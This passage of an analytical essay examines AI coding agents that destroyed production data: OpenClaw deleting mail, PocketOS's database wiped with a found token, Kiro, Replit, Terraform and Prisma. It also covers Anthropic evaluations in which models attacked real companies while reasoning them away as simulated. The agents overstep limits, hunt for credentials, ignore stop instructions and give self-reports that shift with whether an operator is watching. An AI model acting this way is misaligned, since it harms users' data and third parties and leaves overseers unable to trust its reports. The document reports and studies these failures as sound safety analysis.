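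Auto-approval may have risen with experience partly because the experienced users were heavy users who wanted more autonomy from the start. The data covered only people who had signed up after September 19, 2025, and the study appeared on February 18, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then had averaged about five a day.

Anthropic suggests that experienced users switch from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when necessary. That seems plausible, and it may be a good way to supervise programming. But watching protects less against a mismatch than approving each step, because a command like `DROP TABLE orders` can finish before anyone has read it. People also don't seem to have interrupted mostly to prevent disasters. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction, and another 17% of interruptions were because Claude was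 slow, stuck or doing too much.

The agent's performance may well have justified the users' growing trust. Among Anthropic staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. But these results, like a clean record in staging, are evidence of competence, not of how much harm a mistake would do elsewhere.

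None of these figures shows how many permissive sessions ran in isolated environments. A bypass session in a disposable container and one on a laptop with production credentials count equally towards the 25%, so the share of bypass sessions with a mismatch could be very small or very large.

The February study also estimates risk, but for a different group of agents. Based on nearly a million tool calls made through Anthropic's public API, it estimated that 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard and that only 0.8% were irreversible. Claude judged this from the context of each call, and Anthropic acknowledges that these judgements do not distinguish actions in production from tests.

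### The OpenClaw inbox

Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, ran into a mismatch of this kind in February 2026 while using OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to manage email. According to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*, the agent had worked well on a test inbox for weeks, so Yue tried it on a real one. In posts that Willison (2026) reproduces, Yue recalls asking the agent to "check this inbox too" and suggest what to archive or delete, but do nothing without approval.

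The agent began deleting mail anyway. Yue's screenshots show that Yue asked at 6:00 PM what it was doing, then told it to stop three times over the next three minutes. Meanwhile, the agent was issuing commands to delete everything older than February 15 that was not on a list to keep. Yue could not stop it by phone and ran to the computer hosting it. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* reports that the agent stopped only when Yue killed all its processes there. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that it had deleted hundreds of emails by then. Trashed mail is often recoverable for a while, so the lasting loss may have been smaller.

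Two things seem to have gone wrong. The first was the change of environment. The real inbox held much more mail, and that mail mattered. The agent could delete messages in both places, and the only restraint was an instruction in the chat to wait.

Second, the agent reportedly lost that instruction. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when a session grows too long, many agents replace the earlier part with a summary, a process called compaction. Yue believes the large inbox triggered compaction and that the summary left out the instruction to wait.

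The evidence for this is mostly Yue's own account. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) reports that when Yue later asked whether the agent remembered the instruction, it replied, "Yes, I remember, and I violated it". This reply counts somewhat against the explanation but doesn't refute it, because Yue's question had just reminded the agent of the instruction, and a model's account of its earlier behaviour is not a reliable record of what was in its context at the time.

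Either failure alone would have been much less serious. If the agent had lost the instruction in the test inbox, it might have deleted some test messages. If it had followed the instruction in the real inbox, Yue would have received a list of suggestions.

If Yue's explanation is right, moving the agent to the real inbox also caused it to lose the instruction. Weeks of testing could not have revealed the problem, because the test inbox was too small to trigger compaction. If the agent instead still had the instruction and disregarded it, the move mainly explains why the result was so bad.

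The same mechanism exists outside OpenClaw. Anthropic warns that auto mode's classifier can lose a limit the user stated in conversation if compaction removes the message, and advises users who need a guarantee to add a deny rule. A similar block on deletion would have protected Yue's mail whether or not the instruction to wait was still in the agent's context.

### Credentials inherited from the operator

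A program normally runs under the account of the person who starts it. An agent on a developer's laptop can therefore often read the same files as the developer and use the same saved logins.

Suppose the shop's developer signs in to the production system on Monday to check a bill, and the sign-in tool saves the login. On Tuesday, the developer starts an agent in bypass mode to tidy up staging, and the agent's commands can use the saved login. The developer never decided to give the agent access to production, and the autonomy setting has not changed. But the credentials now permit a larger set of actions, *A*, and few of those actions require approval in bypass mode.

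People can do the same with personal agents. Colin Shea-Blymyer, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Fortune (2026) that users could give OpenClaw more authority than they realise. Much of the risk comes from its "skills", add-ons for tasks such as opening files or browsing the web. OpenClaw decides when to use them and how to combine them, so one overly broad permission can affect far more than the task the user had in mind.

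An agent may also look for credentials itself. In one case from Anthropic's internal log, an agent could not log in to a service partway through a task, so it searched configuration files and environment variables for other access tokens instead of asking for help. Auto mode is designed to block such searches because the tokens might belong to a different task. The log also includes an attempt to run migrations, which change a database's structure, on a production database.

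Blocking all access to stored credentials would make many ordinary tasks impossible. Auto mode therefore lets an agent read a project's `.env` file, where developers often keep passwords and addresses, and use each credential with the service it belongs to. This is reasonable when the file contains staging credentials. But if someone has put a production password in it, the agent gets access to production.

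Since version 2.1.257, auto mode also blocks some attempts to use credentials that belong to the computer rather than to the task. Cloud servers, for example, can often request a temporary credential that identifies the machine. An agent that used one could gain whatever access the machine had, even if its operator never entered a password.

Letting an agent inherit an employee's permissions is convenient because the agent works immediately and nobody has to create another account. But a company that gives an employee a production login relies on that person to know which system is live and to be careful with it. The agent gets the same login without any assurance that it will do either. Inherited permissions also played a part in an incident at Amazon, which the next section covers.

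### An environment that changes under the setting

In the first two routes, the setting or the authority extends to a new environment. The environment can also change while the agent's setting and credentials stay the same. Configuration drift is a common cause, and one of its most expensive examples did not involve AI.

Knight Capital was an American brokerage that handled about 10% of trading in listed US shares. On August 1, 2012, its automated order system made millions of unwanted trades in 45 minutes. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US markets, traces the failure back nine years:

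1. In 2003, Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg but left its code on the servers. Setting a software flag, a simple yes-or-no marker, to "yes" could still activate it.
2. In 2005, Knight moved the part of the code that counted completed trades and told Power Peg when an order was full. Nobody tested whether Power Peg still worked.
3. In late July 2012, Knight began installing new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme. The new code was meant to replace Power Peg, and it reused the old flag.
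4. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the installation.
5. On August 1, orders arrived with the flag set to "yes". Seven servers ran the new code. The eighth ran Power Peg, which kept sending orders because it could no longer register that they had been filled.

The system turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks, and Knight lost more than $460 million. The flag had the same value on every server, but it had a different effect on the eighth server than on the other seven. Knight had approved the flag for a group of identical servers, but by then the servers were no longer identical.

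While the orders were still going out, the same mistaken belief led Knight to attempt a repair by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working. New orders with the flag then activated Power Peg on those servers too.

Before the market opened at 9:30 a.m., an internal system sent Knight staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them as they came in. The SEC concluded that a written procedure requiring a second check of the installation could have caught the missed server. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight had agreed to pay $12 million without admitting or denying the findings.

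The effect of an AI agent's autonomy setting, like that of the flag in Knight's system, depends on the system around it. Checking that the setting still has its approved value therefore doesn't show that the agent will behave as approved. The comparison is limited because Knight's system followed fixed rules, whereas an agent might notice that its orders had already gone through and stop.

Knight had already had a smaller failure in October 2011, when it used test data for a weekend disaster-recovery exercise. The data was harmless while the market was closed, but one trading desk was still using it when the market opened on Monday, and the desk's automated price quotes cost the company nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed the system involved and added a check of the test data to its recovery checklist, but the SEC criticised the company for not considering more broadly how its other systems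 might send faulty orders.

An agent's environment can also change unnoticed. Somebody may copy real customer records into a test database, or make a private code repository public. Anthropic explains that before an agent in Claude Code's auto mode sends code to a repository, the classifier checks whether the destination is public, private or trusted. It can therefore respond to changes made after the user chose the setting. A similar check would be harder for a database, which may have no record of who depends on it.

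### An environment with the wrong label

A label may also be wrong from the start. Operators and agents usually identify a system by its name, the current working folder or a description in the prompt, and any of these can point to the wrong system.

In another case from Anthropic's log, a user told an agent to "cancel my job" on a shared group of computers. The agent listed the running jobs and tried to delete the one with the most similar name, which could have belonged to somebody else. In a third case, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", which are separate lines of work in a code repository. The user did not specify which copies to delete and may have meant only those on their own machine, but the agent tried to delete the copies on the shared server, which other people might need.

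A session's current project folder also may not show every setting in effect. Claude Code lets a user move a running session from one project to another. Anthropic says Claude Code then applies the new project's settings, but environment variables from the previous project's settings stay in effect unless the new project replaces them.

Suppose the first project's settings contain the address and password of the live shop's database, and the second project is a demonstration that reads its own database details from variables with the same names. If the second project's settings do not set those variables, the old values remain. The developer then asks the agent to reset the demonstration. The folder name and the project's notes both describe a demonstration, but the reset script connects to the live shop's database.

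Here the developer and the agent have the same wrong information, so asking the agent to confirm where it is might only produce the same wrong answer. An explicit statement in the prompt can also be wrong, as in security tests where AI models were told they were in a simulation when they could reach real systems. In the shop's case, opening a new session in the demonstration folder would clear the variables that came from the first project's settings, but not an address the developer had set in the terminal itself.

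## What happened when coding agents reached production systems?

The shop's accidents are invented, but several companies have had real ones. The most useful to study is PocketOS's loss of its production database in April 2026, because the company's founder and hosting provider both published detailed accounts and disagree about some of the causes.

### PocketOS: a staging task that deleted production

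PocketOS makes software that car rental businesses use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. It kept its database with Railway, a company that hosts software and data. The agent came from Cursor, a code editor, and ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS's founder, Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, gives this sequence of events:

1. The agent was doing a routine task in staging when it ran into a credential mismatch.
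2. Without asking anyone, it set out to fix the problem by deleting a volume, which is the storage that holds a database's files on Railway.
3. It looked for an API token, a kind of password that lets a program give commands to an online service, and found one in a file that had nothing to do with the task.
4. It used the token to send Railway one `volumeDelete` command.
5. Railway deleted the volume that held the production database, and the backups attached to the volume disappeared with it. This took nine seconds.

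Crane had created the token to add and remove the web addresses of PocketOS's services, and did not know that it could also delete volumes. The agent therefore had much more authority than its operator thought. As with the saved login in the shop example, nobody had decided to give the agent access to production.

The declared environment was staging. When Crane asked the agent to explain, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked whether staging and production shared the volume's ID. If this is accurate, it was a clear case of a false belief combined with excess authority. But the reply is no more reliable than OpenClaw's reply to Yue as a record of what led to the command.

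Neither Crane nor Railway explains how the agent got the production volume's ID. Perhaps staging and production really did share a volume, in which case they were never properly separate. Or perhaps the agent used the token to list the account's volumes and picked the wrong one.

Crane calls the reply a confession and says the agent admitted to breaking every safety rule it had been given. However, the one system rule it quoted forbids destructive *git* commands unless the user asks for them. Git is a tool for tracking versions of code, and deleting a Railway volume does not involve it, so an agent could delete the database without breaking that rule. PocketOS also had its own project rules, and the agent's reply opens with what seems to be one of them, a capitalised instruction never to guess. All of these rules were text for the model to read, and Crane rightly points out that such text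 is "advisory, not enforcing".

The agent's autonomy setting is less clear. Crane does not say which mode the agent was running in or whether Cursor displayed any approval prompts. An unsigned post, Clauday's *Cursor + Opus 4.6 wiped a production database in 9 seconds*, claims that the agent was in Plan Mode, which Cursor markets as limiting an agent to reading until the user approves a plan. Crane mentions Plan Mode only when criticising Cursor's record. If it had also failed at PocketOS, Crane would probably have said so there.

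The criticism has some basis. In December 2025 a Cursor user asked an agent to deal with stuck processes on a remote machine. The user complained in *Catastrophic damage and chaos IN PLAN MODE* (2025) that the agent had deleted files, stopped unrelated processes and damaged a code repository, mostly while in Plan Mode. According to Crane, a member of Cursor's team acknowledged a critical bug in how the mode enforced its limits. If the PocketOS agent was also in Plan Mode, a defective product was partly responsible, which is a different problem from a mismatch between the autonomy setting and the deployment. On the available evidence, it is safer to treat the PocketOS agent's setting as unknown.

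### What Railway disputes

Railway agrees about the main facts. Its reply, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirms that the agent found a token on the user's machine and called `volumeDelete` on a production volume, and that nobody had told it to delete a database.

Crane and Abdelwahab disagree mainly about whether Railway's tokens can be restricted. Crane says that they cannot be limited by operation, environment or resource, so each one can do anything. Abdelwahab says that Railway already had narrower kinds. An account token works on everything its owner can reach, a workspace token works in one workspace, and a project token works in one project and can be limited to a single environment. Outside applications can use a separate sign-in system in which users grant specific permissions. PocketOS's token was an account token, the broadest kind.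 Abdelwahab concedes that the process for creating tokens did not make the choice obvious and that the easiest way to create one gave it too much access.

Both seem to be partly right. Crane was wrong to say that tokens could not be restricted by environment, and a token limited to staging could not have deleted the production database. But this token existed to manage web addresses, presumably including those of the live service, so it may have needed to work in production. Abdelwahab does not describe any project token that can change web addresses but not delete volumes. PocketOS could have followed Railway's advice, created a project token for production, and still left the agent with a credential that could delete the database.

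They agree more closely about the missing check. If someone deleted a volume on Railway's website, as people normally do, Railway waited 48 hours before deleting it, and the person could cancel in the meantime. But Railway deleted the volume immediately if a program sent the same instruction through the API, which is the route agents normally use. Railway has since added the same delay to the API, a change that Tom's Hardware reads as an admission of some culpability.

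Railway left this gap unintentionally. Abdelwahab explains that deployment scripts had long relied on the API to carry out commands immediately. A script sends the commands its programmer wrote, so a confirmation step would mostly get in the way. But an agent can send a command nobody planned, and Railway's server could not distinguish an agent's commands from a script's.

Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, put more of the blame on the customer. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports that he told ABC News a "rogue customer AI" had been given a token with full permissions. "Given" is misleading, since Abdelwahab agrees with Crane that the agent found the token itself. Many people online also blamed Crane. *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »* (Baba Aissa, 2026) takes its title from one of them, who said it was entirely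 "this guy's" fault.

ABC News asked Cursor and Anthropic for comment, but Leib's report includes no response from either. In documentation that Crane quotes, Cursor promises guardrails that can stop commands from destroying production environments, but the quote does not show whether those guardrails were switched on at PocketOS or why they did not work.

### When did it happen, and how much was lost?

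The deletion happened on Friday, April 24, 2026. Crane's post refers to "yesterday afternoon" and to customers arriving "this morning — Saturday", and it describes April 23 as the day before the incident. The AI Incident Database's *Cursor* page also gives April 24. Some reports put the deletion a day later. Leib's account implies Saturday, and a news article reproduced in the AI Incident Database's *Report 7311* (2026) gives the date as "Friday, April 25", though April 25 was a Saturday.

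Reports of the loss differ because the situation changed over the weekend. By the time Crane wrote the post, more than 30 hours after the deletion, PocketOS had restored a three-month-old backup. Rental businesses had customers at the counter and no record of who they were. Crane had spent the day helping the businesses reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. The payment company Stripe was still charging PocketOS customers who had signed up recently, but their accounts no longer existed in PocketOS's database.

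According to Leib, Crane announced on Sunday that Railway had recovered the data within 30 minutes of its chief executive finding out. Cooper also says 30 minutes, but counts from making contact with Crane. Both figures leave out the roughly day and a half before that. The reason for the delay is unclear because Crane's first post is contradictory. In it, Crane quotes a public reply that Cooper made soon after the deletion, but later complains that Cooper had not responded publicly at all.

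Abdelwahab says that PocketOS is running again "with all their data". Crane confirmed that the data was back but, in the remarks Leib quotes, did not say whether it was complete. Clauday claims, without giving a source, that 46 minutes of data were permanently lost. The three-month loss that made the story famous was therefore temporary, and any permanent loss was probably small.

PocketOS was lucky that its data could be recovered, which Crane had no way of knowing. Railway warned in its documentation that wiping a volume deletes its backups. Abdelwahab explains that Railway also keeps separate disaster backups at another site, in case hardware fails or a data centre is lost, and that the agent's command had made the customer's backups look unavailable on the website. A customer who relied only on the website would have concluded that everything recent was gone.

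### Amazon's Kiro

In December 2025, a service that shows Amazon's cloud customers what they are spending went down for 13 hours in one region. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, was responsible, citing four people familiar with the matter. They said engineers had allowed Kiro to fix a problem, and it chose to delete and recreate the environment. Employees told the newspaper that Amazon gave its AI tools the same permissions as the person using them. A second person would normally have had to approve a change like this one, but nobody did.

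Amazon rejected the newspaper's explanation and described the problem as one of access control, not AI autonomy. It attributed the outage to user error, specifically misconfigured access controls that gave the engineer's role broader permissions than expected. It said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action. Amazon also stressed that the outage affected a single service and that, by default, Kiro asks for authorisation before it acts.

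The two accounts are more compatible than Amazon's tone suggests. Amazon says the role was too broad, and the newspaper's sources say the agent chose a drastic repair. The outage probably required both. A narrower role would have prevented the deletion, and so would a person who saw the plan and refused it.

Amazon said that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but not whether it asked in this case. Either an engineer approved a plan that took the service down, or somebody had changed the default. The overly broad role explains why Amazon's systems accepted the command, but not why nobody stopped it beforehand. Amazon went beyond correcting the role and made review by a colleague mandatory for access to production, so fewer changes now go ahead on one person's authority, with or without an agent.

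Nothing in either account suggests that anyone thought the environment was a test copy. Kiro may have been working on the system its operator intended, with a level of autonomy suited to a less important one. Both accounts are weak evidence, because the newspaper's sources are anonymous and Amazon, which sells Kiro, would prefer that customers not blame Kiro for an outage.

### GitLab: the same mistake by a person

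Amazon is right that a person can do this kind of damage. On January 31, 2017, an engineer at GitLab, a company that hosts code repositories, deleted most of its production database by hand. GitLab published a postmortem the following month.

GitLab's users depended on a primary database server, and a secondary server kept a copy. Heavy load had caused the copy to fall behind, and late in the evening an engineer was trying to rebuild it. The rebuilding tool needed an empty folder, so the engineer decided to clear the one on the secondary server. But the terminal window was connected to the primary, so the command deleted the data there instead. The engineer noticed within a second or two and stopped the command, but only about 4.5 of roughly 300 gigabytes remained.

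GitLab's regular backups had been failing because of a mismatch between software versions, and the emails that should have reported the failures never arrived. The company restored the database from a snapshot that the same engineer had taken about six hours earlier to load into staging. GitLab was offline for most of a day while it copied the data back. It permanently lost around six hours of changes to the database, including about 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 new user accounts. The code repositories survived.

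This case supports Amazon's reply up to a point. No AI was involved, the engineer was competent and trying to help, and the credential worked on both servers. GitLab's plan to clear the folder on the secondary server was also sensible, and the disaster happened only because the engineer cleared it on the wrong server. One of GitLab's remedies was to change the terminal prompt on its servers so engineers could more easily tell which server they were using.

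But GitLab's case does not show that the agent made no difference at Amazon. To show that, Amazon would need some reason to think that an engineer with the same role would also have chosen to delete and recreate a live environment. The GitLab engineer did not intend to delete the primary database and would certainly have refused if anyone had suggested it, whereas deleting the environment was Kiro's plan, according to the newspaper's sources. The claim that "any tool could have done it" is about authority, and it is true of almost every incident here, but we can't infer much from it about how likely each tool or person is to use that authority badly.

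The deletions also differed in speed. The engineer at GitLab realised the mistake almost at once, but only in time to save a little of the data. At PocketOS, the agent made the deletion with a single request to a remote service, so it could not be interrupted once the request was sent.

### Replit's code freeze

The earliest well-known agent case occurred in July 2025, when Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit's coding agent. Lemkin, who founded SaaStr, a community for people in the business-software industry, had announced a code freeze, an unusual declared environment in which nobody is supposed to change anything. The agent deleted the live database anyway, including its records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies (Fortune, 2025).

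Lemkin had also told the agent not to proceed without human approval, but that instruction, like the freeze, existed only in the conversation. The agent was already connected to the live database because it had been building the application on it, and the freeze changed neither that connection nor the agent's permissions. Lemkin thought the database was now protected, but no technical control stopped the agent from changing it.

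When Lemkin questioned it, the agent said that it had panicked after some queries returned nothing. This explanation became famous but deserves little weight. The agent also told Lemkin that the deletion could not be rolled back, and Lemkin then found that it could. Since the agent was wrong about something a user could easily check, there is little reason to trust its report of its own panic, which nobody can check. The same goes for the written confession at PocketOS.

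In this case the vendor did not dispute the customer's account. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said that the deletion was unacceptable and should never have been possible, and announced that Replit would automatically separate development databases from production ones. The announcement suggests that an agent building an application on Replit had until then used the same database as the application's users.

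### A Terraform file that described the live system

In early 2026 Claude Code destroyed a developer's production setup, including the database and its backup snapshots. The developer lost two and a half years of records, according to the headline reposted by NewMaxx (2026), *Claude Code deletes developers’ production setup, including its database and snapshots*.

The developer, Alexey Grigorev, runs an online course platform and described the accident publicly. Grigorev was moving another website to the same cloud account with Terraform, a tool that creates and removes servers and databases from a written description. Terraform lists everything it manages in a state file. Grigorev had changed computers and left that file on the old one, so Terraform acted as though nothing existed yet and began creating duplicates.

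Grigorev noticed, stopped the process and asked Claude Code to remove the duplicates. After the old state file had been copied across, the agent decided the cleanest method was to have Terraform destroy everything it was managing. But the state file now in use listed the live course platform, so the command applied to the platform itself.

The agent used Grigorev's own access to the cloud account, and nobody made the obvious check of reading the list of what Terraform was about to destroy. Amazon's support staff found a snapshot that Grigorev could not see and restored the database about a day later. Grigorev accepted most of the blame for relying too heavily on the agent. His is the only account of what happened, although a developer has little to gain by inventing a story like this.

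### Supabase: a live database in the field for a disposable one

In July 2026, one address in the wrong place caused the loss of a database hosted by Supabase. A developer was using it for a personal website that compared software tools. The developer had connected Claude Opus 5 directly to the live database, according to *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report whose title quotes the agent's admission of fault. The agent had permission to study the code, run commands and repair the database's structure and contents by itself.

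The developer was also using Prisma, a tool that manages a database's structure through a series of migration files. To compare a database's actual structure with the intended one, older versions of Prisma replay all the migrations in a second, disposable database called the shadow database. The agent ran `prisma migrate diff`, which sounds like a harmless comparison, but it gave the live database's address as that of the shadow database.

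Prisma always empties a shadow database first, so it emptied this one and then rebuilt the tables from outdated migrations. All 22 tables lost their contents, including users, reviews and almost 130 entries about software tools. The old migrations did not include two of the tables, which held blog posts and access keys, so Prisma did not recreate those even as empty tables. The developer recovered most of the data from backups and other sources but still had to rebuild part of the site.

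In this case the developer had knowingly connected the agent to production and expected it to make changes there. Nobody had told the agent that it was in staging. The wrong label was on one field in one command. An operator who checked which database the agent was connected to would have found the intended one.

*Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026) explains why the tool allowed this. Prisma normally creates the shadow database and deletes it afterwards, but hosting companies often do not permit that, so their customers have to supply an address. Prisma then wipes whatever is at that address at the start of every run, without asking for confirmation. Its documentation warns users not to enter the same address for the shadow database and the main database, but the software did not prevent it. Madden, who leads the team that builds Prisma, concludes that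 such accidents are failures of tools and not really of agents.

That is surprisingly frank for a toolmaker, though Madden is also promoting a new version of Prisma without a shadow database. The conclusion goes a little too far. The tool was dangerous, but the agent also chose which address to put in the field, and the developer had given it both the address and the freedom to run commands. Taking away any of the three would have prevented the loss.

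All the information about this incident comes from one anonymous Reddit user. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026) lists three reports, but two of them are summaries of the same event and don't independently confirm it. One summary places the event in early August, which cannot be right because Antipov had written about it on July 30. Madden's explanation at least shows that the story is technically plausible, since Prisma would behave this way if somebody gave it the wrong address.

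### Which route did each mismatch take?

The incidents fit the four routes from the previous section roughly as follows.

| Incident | Most likely route | What the evidence rests on |
|---|---|---|
| PocketOS, 2026 | Inherited authority, through a token on the user's machine | The founder and Railway agree on the command and the token's reach; only the agent's own text says that it took the target for staging |
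| Kiro, 2025 | Inherited authority, through an engineer's role | Anonymous employees against Amazon; both say that the permissions were broad |
| GitLab, 2017 (a person) | Wrong label: a terminal connected to the other server | The company's own detailed postmortem, which does it no credit |
| Replit, 2025 | A changed environment: a freeze that altered neither the agent's access nor its setting | The customer's posts, which Replit's chief executive broadly accepted |
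| Claude Code and Terraform, 2026 | Wrong label: a state file that described the live system | The developer's word alone |
| Supabase, 2026 | Wrong label: the live database entered as the disposable one | One anonymous user's word |

Some of these assignments are debatable. PocketOS would also count as a wrong label if the agent's explanation is true. Replit could count as inherited authority, since the agent had its connection to the live database from the start. I put it under a changed environment because Lemkin believed the freeze had changed what the agent could safely do on its own.

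None of the six incidents clearly involved a setting carried from one place to another, as the OpenClaw inbox case did, but that may only be because people recorded so little about the settings. The Supabase developer let the agent run commands freely, and Lemkin asked for approval in the chat. Crane does not mention a mode, and Amazon describes Kiro's default without saying whether the engineer had kept it. It is fairly clear from every account which credential or connection made the damage possible. Investigators can usually find a token or a role afterwards, but a session's mode may leave no trace unless the software logs it.

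The incidents also cannot show which route is most common. They became famous because the losses were dramatic and somebody chose to publish them, so a company that quietly restored a backup would not appear. Larger collections have a similar problem. The 188 cases gathered by Cyera, a data-security company, show how varied the failures are, but Cyera selected them and sells products to companies worried about such failures. Even a complete list of accidents would not give a rate, because nobody knows how many agent sessions reached production without causing harm.

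There is better evidence that, in all five agent cases, the agent already had or could find a credential that worked on the live system, and that the system accepted the destructive command without requiring a person to confirm it. Crane and Railway agree on this, though they disagree about much else, and Amazon and the newspaper's sources in effect agree too. For the Terraform and Supabase losses, the claim still depends on one developer's account.

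## Can an agent tell that its environment is not the one it was told about?

An agent that noticed it was on a live system could stop, even if its operator had chosen the wrong setting, left a broad credential accessible and mislabelled the server. At PocketOS, the agent could have checked which environment the volume belonged to before deleting it. The difference can be hard to notice, though, because teams build staging to resemble production.

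Realistic data is weak evidence that a database is production if staging databases often contain it too. An agent learns much more from something a staging database would rarely produce. Suppose the shop's developer tells the agent that a database is staging, and that developers are right about this 99 times in 100. The agent finds realistic customer names. If every production database and 80% of staging databases contain such names, the chance that this one is production rises only from 1% to about 1.2%. Then new orders arrive, although nobody is running a test. If that happens in 90% of production databases and 1% of staging databases, the chance rises to about 53%.

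The agent doesn't have to be sure it is in production before it asks. If wiping the live shop would do a thousand times as much harm as an unnecessary pause, the agent should ask whenever the chance that it is in production is above roughly one in a thousand. By that standard it should ask before every reset, even when nothing looks suspicious, but an operator who turns on bypass mode wants to avoid those interruptions.

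The production incidents provide little evidence of how well agents make this judgement, because the only record of what the agents believed is what they wrote when questioned afterwards. Several security tests in 2026 provide better evidence, because the testers had full transcripts, including the reasoning the models wrote as they worked, and could rerun them with details changed.

### Four tests that reached the real internet

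Before releasing a model, Anthropic tests how well it can break into computer systems. In a capture-the-flag exercise, the model receives a fictional scenario and has to retrieve a hidden piece of information, the flag, from a target machine. For these tests, Anthropic switches off the safeguards its products use to block cyberattacks, to measure what the model itself can do.

In July 2026, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and reached the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed three incidents in which models had entered real organisations' systems. Anthropic's fuller assessment, published in September, added a fourth incident, from January, that the first search had missed. A wider search of about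 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

An outside company, Irregular, had built all four tests. Each prompt stated that the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected to the whole internet, and neither company knew. Unlike OpenAI's models, these models did not have to defeat a barrier to reach the internet. None of the prompts specified which systems were in scope.

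| Model | How it came to attack a real system | Response to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | It failed to find the flag at the fictional company, then found a real company with almost the same name | Recognised that the company was real and carried on |
| Claude Mythos 5 | It published a booby-trapped package on a public software registry, and 15 real systems installed it | Considered that the registry might be real, then decided that it was simulated |
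| An internal research model | Its target shut down automatically, and it went looking for the target elsewhere | Decided that the internet was a replica, broke into an outside system, then recognised a real company and stopped |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It accidentally made its target unreachable and could not abandon the task | Treated almost everything it found as part of the exercise |

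In July, Anthropic judged that the Opus 4.7 runs did the most serious damage. In those runs, the model reached a database with several hundred rows of production data, and in at least one it deleted a user's account. Mythos 5's package was online for less than an hour. Anthropic believes that all 15 systems belonged to security companies that install new packages to inspect them, but one of them leaked credentials, which the model used to enter that company's live database.

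Mythos 5 came close to the right conclusion early on, when it wrote that publishing the package on the real registry would be a real attack and was "NOT okay". It then decided that the environment was staged, because it did not recognise the organisations that had issued the websites' security certificates and it took the date on the computers, 2026, as proof. The certificates were genuine. The date was also correct, but a model learns from text that ends some time before its release, so the present can look like an invented future.

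### From an operational failure to biased reasoning

In July, Anthropic considered the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than a failure of the models. The harness is the software that runs a model during a test. Anthropic had given the models a false description of their surroundings and told them to attack something. Realistic-looking systems were little sign that the description was false, because good security exercises include them on purpose. Anthropic was also somewhat encouraged that the internal research model, the newest of the three it had then examined, had stopped without being told to.

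By September Anthropic had also come to blame two faults in the models, though it still regarded the misconfiguration as the immediate cause and thought that none of the incidents would have happened in a properly isolated environment. One fault was biased reasoning, which meant interpreting evidence selectively in ways that justified carrying on. The other was recklessness, a tendency to keep pursuing the task even when that could cause harm. Anthropic said it had been wrong to make strong claims about what the models believed based only on what they had written.

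The July explanation was more incomplete than wrong. The open connection explains how the models could reach real companies, and the false prompt explains why they first assumed that everything was part of the exercise. Neither explains why Mythos 5 kept assuming this for more than a thousand further actions while it tried to register with real email providers and looked for money to pay for a phone number. Anthropic could test whether this was an honest mistake or something worse by giving the model better evidence and seeing what it does.

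### The same evidence, seen fresh

Anthropic first checked whether Mythos 5 could recognise evidence that a system was real. It showed each tool output from the incident to a separate copy of the model, without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model clearly described the evidence as real after only about 1% of its actions. It treated the output as part of the simulation after 72% of them and did not address the question after the other 27%.

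This gap probably overstates the bias. Anthropic asked the fresh copies directly, while the original model only commented if the matter came up. The copies also had not read that there was no internet access. Someone with good reason to trust such a statement should take it into account when interpreting ambiguous evidence, just as the shop's agent should not conclude from a few realistic names that the developer is wrong. The 79% would also be more informative if we knew how often the copies would call truly simulated outputs real.

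The results of a second experiment are harder to explain as reasonable trust in the prompt. Anthropic paused the transcript at many points and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model committed to publishing the package, up to 88% of its answers acknowledged that they might. About 180 actions later the figure was around 15%, and when the model published the package, it was near zero. Evidence that the internet was real had accumulated throughout, so a model that weighed it fairly should have acknowledged possible real effects more often, not less.

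The rate of acknowledgement also changed at each compaction. It fell to near zero after the first and rose to about 40% after the second, perhaps because the summaries kept different information.

Asking the agent is therefore an unreliable check. In Anthropic's tests, the answer also depended on the apparent audience. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm 27% of the time when the question came as a private note that no operator would see, compared with 13% otherwise. When it admitted a small chance of harm and Anthropic asked why it was continuing, it usually (56% of the time) withdrew the admission and insisted that everything was simulated. It stopped or scaled back in only 7% of these cases. In one exchange it put the chance that its target was real at 5%, then lowered this to 1% or 2% when pressed, which was still far too high a risk of attacking somebody else's systems.

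Anthropic also looked for doubts that Mythos 5 had not written down, using tools that translate a network's internal activity into words. In 44 of the 234 actions where the model explicitly called its environment simulated, the tools found some internal sign of "this is real". The tools' output is sometimes made up, and Anthropic treats the result as weak evidence.

### Rerunning the transcripts with different evidence

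In the next set of experiments, Anthropic cut a transcript off at a chosen action, edited what the model had just seen, had the model continue from there many times, and counted how often it still took the action. In longer continuations, another Claude model simulated the outside systems' replies, so the reruns did not affect any real systems.

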